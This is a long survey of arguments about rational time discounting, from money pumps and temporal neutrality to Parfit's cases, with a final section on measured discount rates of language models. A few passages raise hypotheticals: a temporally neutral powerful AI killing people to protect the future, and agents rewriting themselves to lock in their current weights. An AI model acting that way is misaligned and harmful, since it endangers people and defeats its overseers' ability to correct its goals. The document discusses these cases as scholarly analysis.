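The usual argument for a constant rate starts from Strotz's proof that an agent whose discount function slides forward with the present keeps to its plans only if its rate is constant. An agent that abandons its plans can lose money to a trader, and a rational agent would not leave itself open to that. Callender points out a gap in this argument. Most experiments show only that people's preferences on a single day are not stationary, and a trader has nothing to exploit until people change their minds.

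Callender fills the gap with the three properties that Halevy separated. His argument runs as follows.

1. The date of a benefit is in itself no reason to value it more or less. A rational agent therefore ranks rewards at given delays the same way whatever day it is (time invariance).
2. A rational agent does not have preferences that would let a trader charge it for nothing. It therefore ranks two dated rewards the same way whenever it compares them (time consistency).
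3. Time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity, so postponing both rewards equally never changes the agent's ranking.
4. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that stationary preferences, if they also meet four standard conditions for having a utility function at all, take the exponential form.

The last two steps are mathematics, so the dispute is about the ban on arbitrary differences and the argument from exploitation.

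### Paying to end up where you started

Suppose the agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) is due to receive 16 units of utility on Tuesday. On Monday a trader offers to replace them with 30 units on Wednesday, for an immediate fee of 1 unit. The agent values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it pays. On Tuesday the trader offers to swap back for another half a unit. The agent now values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it pays again. It ends up with its original 16 units, minus both fees.

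This is worse than turning down both offers, whether judged by Monday's weights or Tuesday's. If the trader comes back every week, the agent pays 78 units a year and gets nothing in return. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

A constant rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection against the trader. The agent that keeps counting from Monday also pays for the first swap, but on Tuesday it still prefers the 30, so it won't pay to swap back. An agent that discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9 on Monday and δ = 0.5 on Tuesday has a constant rate on each day, yet it pays both fees. The money pump therefore supports time consistency at most. Callender's argument for a constant rate also needs the ban on arbitrary differences, which is supposed to rule out counting from Monday.

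The agent that paid both fees was also naive, because it expected to keep the 30. A sophisticated agent foresees on Monday that it would swap back. It refuses the first trade, because by Monday's weights the two trades together would leave it with 6.75, while refusing leaves it with 8. It would still pay for a swap that nobody could reverse, as it would for any other way of binding itself.

Foresight does not protect an agent from every trader, though. Suppose a sophisticated agent already owns the 30, and a trader announces that on Tuesday he will offer 16 immediately in exchange for it. Monday's self knows that Tuesday's self will accept, and that the trade would reduce what Monday's self expects to receive from a value of 10 to 8. Monday's self would therefore pay up to 2 for the trader to stay away. If it pays 1, the agent still has the 30 but has lost 1 unit. A free way to lock up the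 30 would remove the threat, so a sophisticated agent is safe only if it can bind itself cheaply.

### One person or several

Suppose two partners take turns managing a household account. On Monday one pays a fee to exchange an early payment for a later one, and on Tuesday the other pays a fee to reverse the exchange. The household loses both fees because the partners disagree and fail to cooperate, though neither has contradictory preferences. If an agent's selves are related in the same way, the trader's profit is not evidence that any one of them is irrational.

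Defenders of the exploitation argument can reply that a person differs from a couple because the same person pays both fees, remembers the first when paying the second, and could have settled the matter in advance. This reply assumes that the demands of rationality apply to a whole life and not just to each moment. McClennen and his critics disagreed about the same assumption when they debated whether it is rational to keep to a plan.

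Callender is more concerned with the trader, who can profit only by knowing that the agent will change its mind and at what prices. Few people ever meet such a trader. Callender compares an exponential agent, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, to an agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24. The second agent will reverse its preference only if the later of two rewards is between 2 and about 2.08 times as large as the earlier one. If nobody ever offers it that choice, the two agents behave identically, and it seems odd to call one of them irrational.

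Callender adds that philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case involving beliefs. If someone's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that together are certain to lose them money. Some conclude that such beliefs are irrational. Others object that avoiding every such set would require certainty about all truths of logic, even those the person lacks evidence for, and that the same beliefs would also guarantee a profit on the opposite bets. Callender thinks the link between being exploitable and being irrational is at least as weak for preferences.

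One could answer that the loss is only a symptom. The hyperbolic agent reverses its ranking of the same two rewards between Monday and Tuesday without learning anything new, and that might be a fault even in a world without traders. But defenders of constant discounting must then explain why a person's preferences on different days have to match. Callender doubts that they do. Someone who bought a bright orange car because they had preferred one ten years earlier would seem strange, not especially rational. He cites a study in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens, Berber Kramer and Lisette Swart (2017), in which 43 percent of people made time-inconsistent choices. Those who chose inconsistently despite having stationary preferences tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, and it was sensible of them to change their minds.

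These examples show that few real reversals are clear violations of time consistency, but they do not count against time consistency itself. An income shock is news and a new taste in cars is a change in utility, whereas in the Monday example only the date has changed. Callender accepts a constant rate as the right standard when almost nothing will change, as when you set an alarm for the next morning, but he suspects that such cases are rare.

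He also considers extending the standard to other cases by requiring constancy only in a person's deepest preferences. For example, someone whose favourite ice cream changes from coffee to chocolate may always have wanted whichever flavour they would enjoy most. But an observer could then redescribe any behaviour as fitting a constant rate, so economists could never test whether people meet the standard.

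Even an exponential discounter can come to regret a plan. Suppose a person with δ = 0.5 a day can have a party worth 10 on Saturday that will bring a loss of 30 on Monday. On Saturday the loss counts for only 7.5, so the person has the party. On Monday the party is in the past and only the loss counts, so the person regrets it. Applying the same formula to past days would remove the regret, but it would give implausible weights. With δ = 0.97, a pleasure from 100 days ago would count 21 times as much as one today. Callender treats this regret as a preference reversal that economists overlook. It is milder than the hyperbolic agent's reversal, because by Monday it is usually too late to change the decision.

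### Whether a date is an arbitrary difference

Adam Smith, Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls all accepted the ban on arbitrary differences. They held that a person should care equally about every part of their life, apart from differences in certainty or in the capacity to enjoy things. The ban seems to weigh against the agent that keeps measuring delays from Monday, because two copies of it that fixed their weights on different days would disagree about the same rewards even though they differ only in that date.

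But the same discount weights can be justified, as they are for Sozou's agent, which arrives at them by learning about risk. The ban on non-constant discounting applies only to pure time preference, so anyone applying it must separate pure time preference from other reasons for discounting.

Callender doubts that it is useful to separate pure time preference from other reasons for discounting. People age, die and change in predictable ways, and nothing in our world ages in reverse. To isolate pure time preference, we would have to imagine a person to whom none of this applies, and it is unclear why that person's preferences should guide ours. Moving the entire contents of the world forward by a year does little more than rename the years. No one should care about that, but this doesn't help us decide how to value benefits in different years of an actual life. He suggests that we treat time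 as we treat space. People prefer to live far from a rubbish dump because of its smell, and nobody supposes that they also have a "pure" preference about distance.

Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, defends the ban with two replies. The first is that a preference can be arbitrary even when there is an ordinary reason behind it. Someone may want a free donut today rather than next week because waiting is unpleasant, which is a relevant consideration. But if they greatly overestimate how unpleasant the wait will be, they give that consideration more weight than it deserves. The ban can therefore apply even if no one has first isolated a pure time preference.

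Smartt's other reply is that a rule can be valid even if it is hard to tell who breaks it. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice would choose Rome over mountaineering and staying at home over Rome, but mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences are circular, which is normally a sign of irrationality. Maurice can defend himself by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, and so is a different option from just staying at home. Broome answers that some differences are too slight to justify a preference. Jamie Dreier, another philosopher, answers that the new description may be false, because there is a fact about what Maurice prefers. Smartt thinks the same is true of time preferences. If someone really cares about the date for its own sake, they break the rule even if their preferences could be described more charitably.

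This answers the complaint that nobody could apply the ban, but Smartt acknowledges that it is not a positive argument for the ban. The ban also has a problem that neither reply addresses. An exponential discounter with a rate above zero values a benefit less merely because it comes later, and coming later is as much a matter of position in time as falling in a particular year. Preston Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* accepts a conditional form of Callender's argument, that if discounting is rationally permissible at all, then so is discounting at a changing rate. But Greene thinks the correct rate is zero. Anyone defending a constant rate of, say, 3 percent has to explain why a benefit's nearness may affect how much we value it when its date may not.

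### Neutrality about the present and about dates

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, derives a constant discount rate without invoking a trader. He starts from temporal neutrality, the view that when a benefit occurs is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less. He divides this view in two, following the philosopher John McTaggart's 1908 distinction between locating an event relative to the present, as past, present or future, and locating it relative to other events, as earlier or later. "Carter's presidency is in the future" was once true and is now false, whereas "Nixon was president before Carter" stays true.

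Tensed neutrality is indifference to where an event lies relative to the present. Tenseless neutrality is indifference to where it lies on the calendar. The preprint, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, connects each to one of Halevy's properties:

- Leave 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday where they are, and let the present move from Monday to Tuesday. If the position of the present doesn't matter, the ranking stays the same, so preferences are time-consistent.
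- Move the present and both rewards forward together by a week. If the calendar doesn't matter, the ranking again stays the same, so preferences are time-invariant.

Stationarity and the exponential form then follow as before. The agent with sliding weights of 1/(1 + t) violates tensed neutrality, and the agent that counts from Monday violates tenseless neutrality. The derivation doesn't determine the size of the rate, because both kinds of neutrality, as Callender defines them, allow the gap between two rewards to matter.

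Few philosophers defend a special concern for near events, so tensed neutrality gives time consistency a better basis than the trader argument did, at least for future benefits. Tenseless neutrality is harder to accept as it stands. Nobody thinks Strotz should have been indifferent to his birthday champagne arriving a week late. Callender favors the reply that birthday champagne is a different good from ordinary champagne. Once the utility of an outcome includes everything that matters about its date, we can assume time invariance and focus on preferences that reverse as time passes.

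This reply has a problem like the one in Maurice's case. The agent that counts from Monday could say that it does not discount at all, and that 16 on Tuesday has a utility of 8 and 30 on Wednesday a utility of 10 because Tuesday's and Wednesday's rewards are different goods. It would then have a constant rate of zero. Any fixed-origin discounter could say the same, so without a limit on when rewards on different dates count as different goods, having a constant rate would mean only being time-consistent. Such a limit would be another ban on arbitrary differences. Callender leaves open whether the derivation is convincing, though he thinks it is a better case for stationarity than any he had seen.

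### Caring about the whole future

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, deny these arguments' assumption that a rational agent can be time-consistent without giving up anything important. They distinguish between the utility of a day, which comes from what happens on it, and a person's well-being that day, which also depends on what the person can look forward to.

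Suppose you have won a trip to Hawaii that takes place in two weeks. By the exponential formula, your well-being today is today's utility plus the discount factor δ times your well-being next week, which already includes the trip, discounted by a week. The trip therefore matters to you now only because it will raise your well-being next week. Galperti and Strulovici see no reason why you shouldn't also care directly about your well-being during the trip. They note that the same formula, applied to a family, would describe grandparents who care about you only because your happiness makes your parents happy.

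They prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when its well-being depends only on what it consumes now and its well-being in the next period. An agent that also cares directly about its well-being in later periods will revise its plans.

For example, a person might on any day give a weight of 0.45 to the next day's well-being and 0.45², or 0.2025, to that of the day after. On Monday, a unit of utility on Tuesday is worth 0.45. A unit on Wednesday is worth 0.2025 directly and another 0.2025 because it raises Tuesday's well-being by 0.45, for a total of 0.405. The person therefore values 16 units on Tuesday at 7.2 and 30 on Wednesday at 12.15, and plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 units count in full, while the 30 are worth only 13.5 because there is no longer a day in between whose well-being they also raise, so the person takes the 16.

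These weights on utility are quasi-hyperbolic, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. In general, if the weight on well-being t periods ahead is γα^t, then

β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α.

A person can therefore look present-biased without any special attraction to the present, because each self cares about more of the future than the exponential formula allows. Economists often judge what is good for such people by setting β to 1. Galperti and Strulovici suggest that the person's own weights may be a better guide, since they directly include well-being in every later period.

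Discounting from a fixed date does not avoid Galperti and Strulovici's result. An agent that discounts this way is time-consistent because each of its selves, in effect, cares about everything after tomorrow only insofar as it affects the well-being of tomorrow's self. So if they are right, their objection applies to time consistency itself, not merely to a constant discount rate.

An exponential discounter can reasonably answer that it cares directly about what happens on every future day and counts each day once. Tuesday's well-being already includes Wednesday, so adding Wednesday's well-being separately looks like counting the same day twice. Galperti and Strulovici think of well-being as a real state, made up partly of present pleasure and partly of satisfaction with what lies ahead, so on their view a better outlook on Tuesday is a benefit in itself. The disagreement is over whether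 a person has reason to care how life will look from each future day, as well as what will happen on it.

### Constant and declining rates in public policy

Callender's orange car shows how changing tastes complicate any demand for consistency. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, states the demand so that it applies only to the weights on time and lets tastes change. The main example is a government in which people with different values hold the same office over the years but use the same official discount rates.

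To measure how much weight a decision maker gives to a period, Webb starts with two plans that the decision maker likes equally. Both include the same mediocre outcome, but in different periods. He then replaces that outcome in both plans with the same better one. The decision maker will now prefer the plan whose improved period has more weight. Webb calls this comparison a time tradeoff and proves that its result depends only on the discount function, not on what the decision maker values.

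He then states two conditions. Time tradeoff invariance requires that if two periods have equal weight today, two periods at the same delays from a later decision date have equal weight on that date. Any institution that keeps using one schedule of rates by delay accepts this. Time tradeoff consistency requires that two calendar periods with equal weight today still have equal weight when someone compares them later. Given invariance and some standard conditions, consistency holds exactly when the discount rate is constant.

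The United States Office of Management and Budget recommends a constant discount rate of 2 percent a year, while the British Treasury uses 3.5 percent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 percent for 31 to 75 years and 2.5 percent beyond that. Suppose a government can pay for an improvement that lasts either for the ten years from 2067 to 2076 or for the fifteen years from 2077 to 2091. The table shows the weight of the later period relative to the earlier one.

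| Schedule | Judged in 2026 | Judged in 2066 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, constant 2 percent | 17 percent more | 17 percent more |
| United Kingdom, declining with delay | 4 percent more | 2 percent less |

In 2026, a British government that followed its schedule would plan for the later period, but in 2066 it would switch to the earlier one. The ministers of 2066 may care about different things, but the schedule alone would cause the switch, so nobody could excuse it as a change of taste.

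Webb identifies the principle that separates the two schedules but does not claim that governments must accept it. Britain could also avoid the switch without adopting a constant rate by attaching its rates to calendar years, with 3.5 percent up to 2056 and 3 percent for the following 45 years. It would then violate time tradeoff invariance, because a government in 2060 would discount the following year at 3 percent, whereas the government of 2026 used 3.5 percent. The only reason for the difference would be the date on which the schedule began.

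## Whether rationality requires not discounting at all

An agent with a constant discount rate keeps to its plans, however high the rate. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5 a day, an agent would take 1 unit of utility now over 1,000 units in ten days, because it values the later reward at only 0.98. It would have planned the same choice at any earlier date. Time consistency therefore gives an agent no reason to be patient. Greene illustrates this with two people who never exercise in the morning, a hyperbolic discounter who sets an alarm and then ignores it and an exponential discounter who never sets one.

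Most economists treat inconsistent discount rates as a sign of irrationality, but not rates above zero. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, thinks it irrational to discount utility at all. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Rizzo and Whitman reply that his position is defensible but highly uncommon among economists. Philosophers, however, almost uniformly think the rate of pure time preference should be zero, according to the philosopher Toby Ord.

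### Sidgwick, Ramsey and Greene

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a moment's coming earlier is no reason to care more about it. He was comparing feelings that a person could forecast equally well, so his view allows discounting for uncertainty. An agent that accepts it can still behave like an exponential discounter if its rewards face a known, constant risk of being lost.

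Sidgwick was writing about a single life. Frank Ramsey asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save, and so had to compare different generations. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. In the same article he worked out the consequences of a positive rate and explained why it had to be constant. If the rate were higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 differently from people alive in 2000. Ramsey therefore had a consistency argument for a constant rate almost thirty years before Strotz, separate from his ethical argument for a rate of zero.

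Greene applies the neutral view to a person who would rather have one cookie now than two tomorrow, mainly because now is sooner. On this view, the choice brings less pleasure overall, by the person's own estimate, and the reason for it is arbitrary. The loss of pleasure isn't decisive by itself, because someone who defends the choice will say that getting the pleasure sooner is worth the loss. Calculating pleasure "overall" also assumes that every day counts equally, which is the point in dispute. So the argument has to depend mainly on the charge of arbitrariness.

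That charge does not help anyone who defends a constant rate above zero. Greene compares quoting Sidgwick in support of such a rate to quoting an anarchist, who thinks all taxation is theft, in support of a flat tax. He also asks why one person must always use the same rate if different people may use different ones. He thinks the choice is between a zero rate and permissiveness, the view that any way of discounting is allowed.

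On his account, economists ended up between the two for historical reasons. William Stanley Jevons and others in the nineteenth century held that the timing of a pleasure should not matter, once we allow for uncertainty. Later economists stopped judging what people want and asked only whether their preferences were consistent. They still disliked discounting, so they criticised the one part of it that looked inconsistent. But preferring different things on different days is not a contradiction in the way that holding incompatible preferences at the same moment is.

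### The man who ignored Tuesdays

Whether rationality requires zero discounting or permits other time preferences depends on whether a preference can be irrational in itself. David Hume thought it could not, and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, gives the example of someone with a strange fetish for receiving goods on a particular date. In the Humean tradition that preference is permissible, because we can criticise preferences only when they are inconsistent with one another.

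Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known challenge to Hume. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will hurt him just as much as it would on any other day. Parfit concluded that the preference is irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

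An economist could fault this man without disagreeing with Hume, because when Tuesday comes he minds the pain like anyone else and would undo his earlier choice if he could. Suppose instead that he gives Tuesdays no weight at any time, even while they are happening. His weights are then fixed to the calendar, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem he is time-consistent and the economist's objection no longer applies. If he still seems irrational, the fault must lie in what he cares about. But this case is harder to believe, since it's doubtful that someone who does not mind a sensation at all is in pain.

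The Humean philosopher Sharon Street also answered the original case, arguing in 2009 that if we imagine such a man in full, with a complete understanding of what his Tuesdays will be like, he seems very odd but not clearly mistaken.

Even people who agree with Parfit that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational may hesitate to say the same of a bias toward the near future. Almost everyone has that bias, and their concern fades gradually the further away an event is, while a Tuesday differs from a Wednesday only in name. Parfit discussed a man whose bias falls between these two. He cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about anything later, so a pain 13 months away counts for half as much as one 11 months away. His bias depends on nearness, like the common one, but its one-year cutoff looks as arbitrary as midnight on Monday. A defender of discounting has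 to explain why discounting gradually is any less arbitrary than discounting in a single step.

### Pain that is already over

People also care less about experiences that are over. In another of Parfit's cases, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either you had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday, or you will have a painful one-hour operation later today. Most readers hope they had the ten-hour one. Philosophers call this preference future bias. According to *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, philosophers until recently treated it as quite different from near bias, and most condemned only near bias.

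Greene and Sullivan's *Against Time Bias* (2015) argues that this combination is untenable. The argument concerns future-biased people who also want to avoid choices they are sure to regret. Suppose a woman has no near bias and can book the same excellent dinner for Tuesday or Friday. If she books Tuesday, then on Wednesday she will wish she had chosen Friday, because a finished dinner no longer counts for her. If she books Friday, she will never wish she had booked Tuesday. To avoid regret, she should put off every pleasure and bring forward every pain, although she thinks the timing makes them no better or worse. She might even accept a poorer dinner. If Tuesday's is worth 10 and Friday's 9, booking Tuesday leads to a regret of 9 on Wednesday, while booking Friday leads to a regret of only 1 before Tuesday's dinner would have taken place.

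Critics reply that regrets come in degrees and change with time, so a person can weigh them without acting irrationally. The woman could ignore Wednesday's regret on the grounds that it will be gone by Saturday, when both dinners are over. She could also decide that avoiding regret doesn't matter much to her.

Even if the argument works, it gives someone who sees nothing wrong with near bias no reason to abandon it, because Greene and Sullivan conclude only that those who reject near bias should accept complete temporal neutrality. A person who is certain that it makes sense to be glad a pain is over may instead decide that position in time matters, and become more tolerant of near bias. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that common sense approves of some of these attitudes and not others, but that it is surprisingly hard to justify any of them.

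### Why "now" and "me" may stand or fall together

Sidgwick saw a difficulty in his own position. A prudent egoist cares equally about every moment of his own life but more about himself than about other people. Sidgwick wrote that if someone may ask why he should give up his own happiness for another person's, someone else may ask why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater future one.

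Parfit built this into an argument against the theory that each person should do what is best for their own life as a whole. On that theory, reasons can depend on who you are but not on when you act, and Parfit thought this left it open to attack from both sides. A moralist can demand neutrality between people as well as between times. Someone at the other extreme can hold what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which you have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil your present desires. An agent that accepts the simplest form of the present-aim theory will discount as it now does, and if it can rewrite itself, it will keep its present weights. Parfit preferred a form on which some desires are irrational even when they fit with all the others. Someone who accepts that form could call the man who ignored Tuesdays irrational and still leave open whether near bias is irrational.

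Defenders of neutrality answer that a life differs from a population because the person who makes a sacrifice within a life is compensated for it. If you give up 16 units on Tuesday to get 20 on Wednesday, you receive the gain yourself, but if you give them up for a stranger, nobody compensates you. The philosopher David Brink has relied on this point. Its strength depends on how closely the Tuesday and Wednesday selves are connected. Parfit himself thought that the psychological links that make your future matter to you weaken over the years, and he suggested that we might therefore rationally care less about our distant future. That would be a discount for weaker connections, however, so a person who expected to change very little would have almost no reason to apply it.

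### Whether any preference is purely about time

If nobody ever cared about time itself, the neutral view would have little to criticise. Callender raised this worry because people age, and Miller, Norton and Latham, in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, extend it to anyone who makes decisions. Choosing between two actions requires knowing what similar actions led to before, which requires memories or other records of the past. Records can form only where entropy (roughly, disorder) increases in one direction of time, and that increase also makes things age. So anyone able to choose is ageing, and never faces two options that differ only in their dates.

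They add evidence that people's answers depend on whether they think they can act. In one study, participants rated their agreement with statements such as that they would rather learn they will eat a meal they dislike tomorrow than learn they ate it yesterday. Most people wanted the bad meal in the past and the good one in the future. In another study, participants moved a slider between yesterday and tomorrow, and the vast majority put both meals in the future. The researchers suspect that moving the slider made the future feel open, so people hoped to avoid the bad meal or make it less unpleasant. If so, their preference was not purely about time.

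A further survey asked people about near and distant meals in both the past and the future. On average, people wanted good meals close to the present and bad ones far from it, but large groups had the opposite preference or none at all. A person's answers about the future did not predict their answers about the past. Many people therefore already report a discount rate of zero, at least for imaginary meals. Miller and colleagues conclude that rules for pure time preferences, if such preferences exist, would be useless for making decisions.

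Greene gives a reply close to Smartt's. Suppose you prefer one fish and chip shop both because it is cheaper and because it is more likely to give you food poisoning. The low price is a good reason, but it doesn't make the other reason a good one, even if nobody ever chooses a shop for the food poisoning alone.

This reply preserves the principle but leaves open how often it applies. Greene concedes that no experiment has proved that nearness itself influences people, but finds it plausible. The uncertainty is smaller for an artificial agent. If a program calculates the probability of each outcome and then multiplies that outcome's utility by a separate weight for delay, that weight is a pure time preference, however much the program ages.

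### Trouble with a rate of zero

Neutrality also creates problems. Ramsey remarked that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. If a society expects to grow for ever, the undiscounted total of its utility is infinite under many plans, so the totals cannot be used to rank them. Ramsey got round this by assuming that utility has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it.

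Even with limited rewards, a neutral agent that never dies may have no best plan. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits, so waiting one more step is always better. Even slight discounting solves this problem. With δ = 0.999, the agent stops at step 31 and collects 0.97. The economist Tjalling Koopmans described a similar puzzle, which Greene cites as his only reservation about condemning near bias. Greene would allow a very slight bias in the context of eternal life, and he counts this as part of the neutral view.

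Most agents can expect to end at some point, and that risk supplies the small discount they need. Their more pressing problem is the size of the future. The forum post *Rationalists don't care about the future* points out that an agent that discounts has almost no reason to care whether life ever spreads beyond one planet. But it adds that without discounting, the distant future outweighs the present, so a powerful AI might kill most people now if they threatened what could come later. Temporal neutrality alone does not require such killing, since an agent may accept moral limits on how it pursues the good. Without those limits, a neutral agent could be more dangerous than an impatient one.

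### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In his January 2008 blog post *Against Discount Rates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, accepted discounting for inflation, for risk and for what resources could earn elsewhere. But he rejected the idea that clean water for a poor family is in itself 5 percent more important in 2008 than clean water for a similar family in 2009, and he compared discounting of this kind to racial discrimination.

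He also argued from compound interest. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, sparing one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later. Applying the same formula to the past, he calculated that someone with this rate should burn 1.2 billion people alive today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. He credited Carl Shulman with a related argument, that an AI discounting at 5 percent would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend all its resources on time travel.

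The example of the 168 people is the strongest of these because it applies the formula only to the future, where economists do use it. The other two assume that the weight on a benefit keeps growing the further it lies in the past. An agent that gives past benefits no weight avoids both objections, though it then needs a reason for treating the past and the future so differently. All three examples also concern other people, and someone could agree that it is unfair to discount a stranger's suffering but see nothing wrong in discounting their own pleasures.

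Yudkowsky added that anyone who discounts at a changing rate must "wage war" on their future selves, with one self paying to arrange an outcome and the next paying to reverse it. A commenter replied that selves with different goals need no more go to war than two people with different goals. The earlier self can keep its money, as the sophisticated agent did when it refused the trader's first swap. The selves can also make a bargain or have a third party enforce a commitment. The reply is a good answer to the claim that war is unavoidable, but bargaining is harder between selves than between two people, because the later self acts when the earlier one can no longer respond and has already received whatever the earlier one left it. The commenter suggested that the earlier self might still have some bargaining power if both reason about what agents like them should do, as some unorthodox theories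 of rational choice recommend.

The economist Robin Hanson defended discounting as an accurate account of what people care about. He argued that we can see how much we value our ancestors without a time machine. Many of them wanted their descendants to remember and revere them, and we could do so today but mostly don't bother. Each generation would prefer to divide resources differently, so Hanson proposed deals across time, in which we invest for future people and they agree to honour us. Such a deal has the same weakness as a bargain between selves, because future people will already have the money when their turn comes to honour us. His evidence also shows only how people behave, so Yudkowsky could accept all of it and reply that we treat our ancestors badly.

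Shulman answered Hanson with an agent that gives full weight to benefits within a year, half weight to those between one and a hundred years away, and none to anything later. He noted that if the agent could modify itself, it would want its formula to measure time from the date of the modification instead of from a moving present. It would then care about nothing that happened more than a hundred years after that date. Shulman described this way of fixing an agent's present weights four years before abramdemski's post. Hanson agreed that agents that care little about the future could do it great damage if they had the power.

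### What could persuade an agent that discounts

Shulman's agent would not choose to stop discounting, because judged by its present weights, a neutral successor would make worse choices than one that kept those weights. The same is true of any agent that discounts, including exponentially. If such an agent becomes neutral anyway, it must have some other reason that already matters to it.

An impatient agent might wish that it cared equally about all of its future. Some smokers similarly want a cigarette and wish that they didn't, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such second-order desires central to his account of what it is to be a person. The agent's wish is one of its present preferences, although D(t) does not describe it, and the agent can weigh that wish against what it would lose by becoming neutral.

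A hyperbolic agent can lose surprisingly little by becoming neutral about time. Suppose that the investment that turns 1 unit into 2 after 30 days is available every day. An agent that fixes weights of 1/(1 + t) on day 0 refuses it for the first 29 days, whereas a neutral successor accepts from the start. By the day-0 weights, the 29 extra investments lose about 2.6 units in total. An exponential agent with δ = 0.97 would always refuse, so its neutral successor would lose about 0.2 units on each investment forever, or about 6.6 units in total after discounting. The hyperbolic agent seems far more impatient on the first day, but it will become patient anyway, so it needs a weaker wish to be neutral than the exponential agent does.

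An agent might also come to believe that its discounting is a mistake, in the simplest case a mistake about facts. Greene suggests that our concern with nearness may have evolved as a rule of thumb for judging how likely a reward is to arrive. Someone who cares only about getting rewards, and who learns that a particular one is certain, has reason to ignore the rule. Designers can create the same mistake in a program. If they set δ at 0.97 because the program has a 3 percent chance of breaking down each day, and later make it reliable, it will keep discounting at 3 percent. A program that estimated the risk for itself would stop discounting once the risk was gone.

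Learning where a preference came from does not have the same effect when the agent wants the earlier benefit for its own sake. Evolution also explains why people like sugar, and few give it up for that reason. Sidgwick's argument might persuade the agent to change its weights, but only if the agent cares about having preferences that it can justify, or has a general aim of doing whatever it has most reason to do. An agent that only maximises utility weighted by D(t) could follow every step of the argument, and even agree that its weights are arbitrary, without having any motive to change them.

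## Time preferences measured in AI systems

The simulated agents in earlier sections discounted the future because someone wrote a discount function into them. Developers do not normally write one into a large language model, a program trained to predict and produce text. Any time preferences such a model has come from training, and researchers have to infer them from its choices, as they do with people.

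### Finding k from a set of choices

Suppose a model must choose between $31 today and $85 in seven days. If it discounts a sum t days away by a factor of 1/(1 + kt), it values the two equally when 85/(1 + 7k) = 31, or when k is about 0.25 per day. Choosing the $85 implies a k below that, and choosing the $31 implies a k above it. In general, a hyperbolic discounter waits t days only if the later sum is at least 1 + kt times the immediate one.

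Each such question tests one value of k. A questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby has 27 of them, and a respondent's score is the k that best fits the answers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave the questionnaire to a Gemini model, a Claude model and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). In some runs they told the Qwen models to answer as heroin patients, who discount more steeply than other people.

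They then used a second method on the Qwen models. For each question, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model switched its choice. The sum at which it switched gives a value of k for that question.

| Respondent | k on the questionnaire, per day | Delay that halves a reward's value | Questions with a switch, out of 27 | Median k at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
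| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 | 400 days | 26 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3 4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 244 days | 24 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0016 | 625 days | 8 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | 400 days | 9 | 0.002 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 days | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days | Not tested | Not tested |

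Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that, without a persona, the models' discount rates are five to eight times lower than the human figure of 0.013. The gap is smallest, at three times, for the 4B model playing a heroin patient.

On the second test, the 4B model's median k is seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human controls' questionnaire score. Its k reached 0.657 on one question, and no single k fits answers that vary this much. People did not take this test, so it can't show whether the models are more or less patient than people. But it does show that a low questionnaire score is poor evidence of a stable, patient preference.

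Neither method can show that a model discounts hyperbolically, because both calculate k by assuming a hyperbolic discount function. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave open which discount function fits language models.

### Reasoning before answering

The researchers also had the Qwen models write out their reasoning before choosing. With reasoning, the 4B model switched its choice on only 10 questions, compared with 26 without it. On the others, it usually kept taking the immediate sum however large the later one became. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it gave possible inflation over those seven days as a reason not to wait.

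Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this amplified present bias, but the questionnaire can't detect present bias in the economists' sense. Every question offers the smaller sum today, so a model that gives extra weight to immediate rewards would look the same as one that is just very impatient.

They also report that reasoning made the 8B model "paradoxically patient", but this applies to the model when it was playing a heroin patient. In that role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. Without the persona, reasoning barely changed the 8B model's average k, from 0.084 to 0.086.

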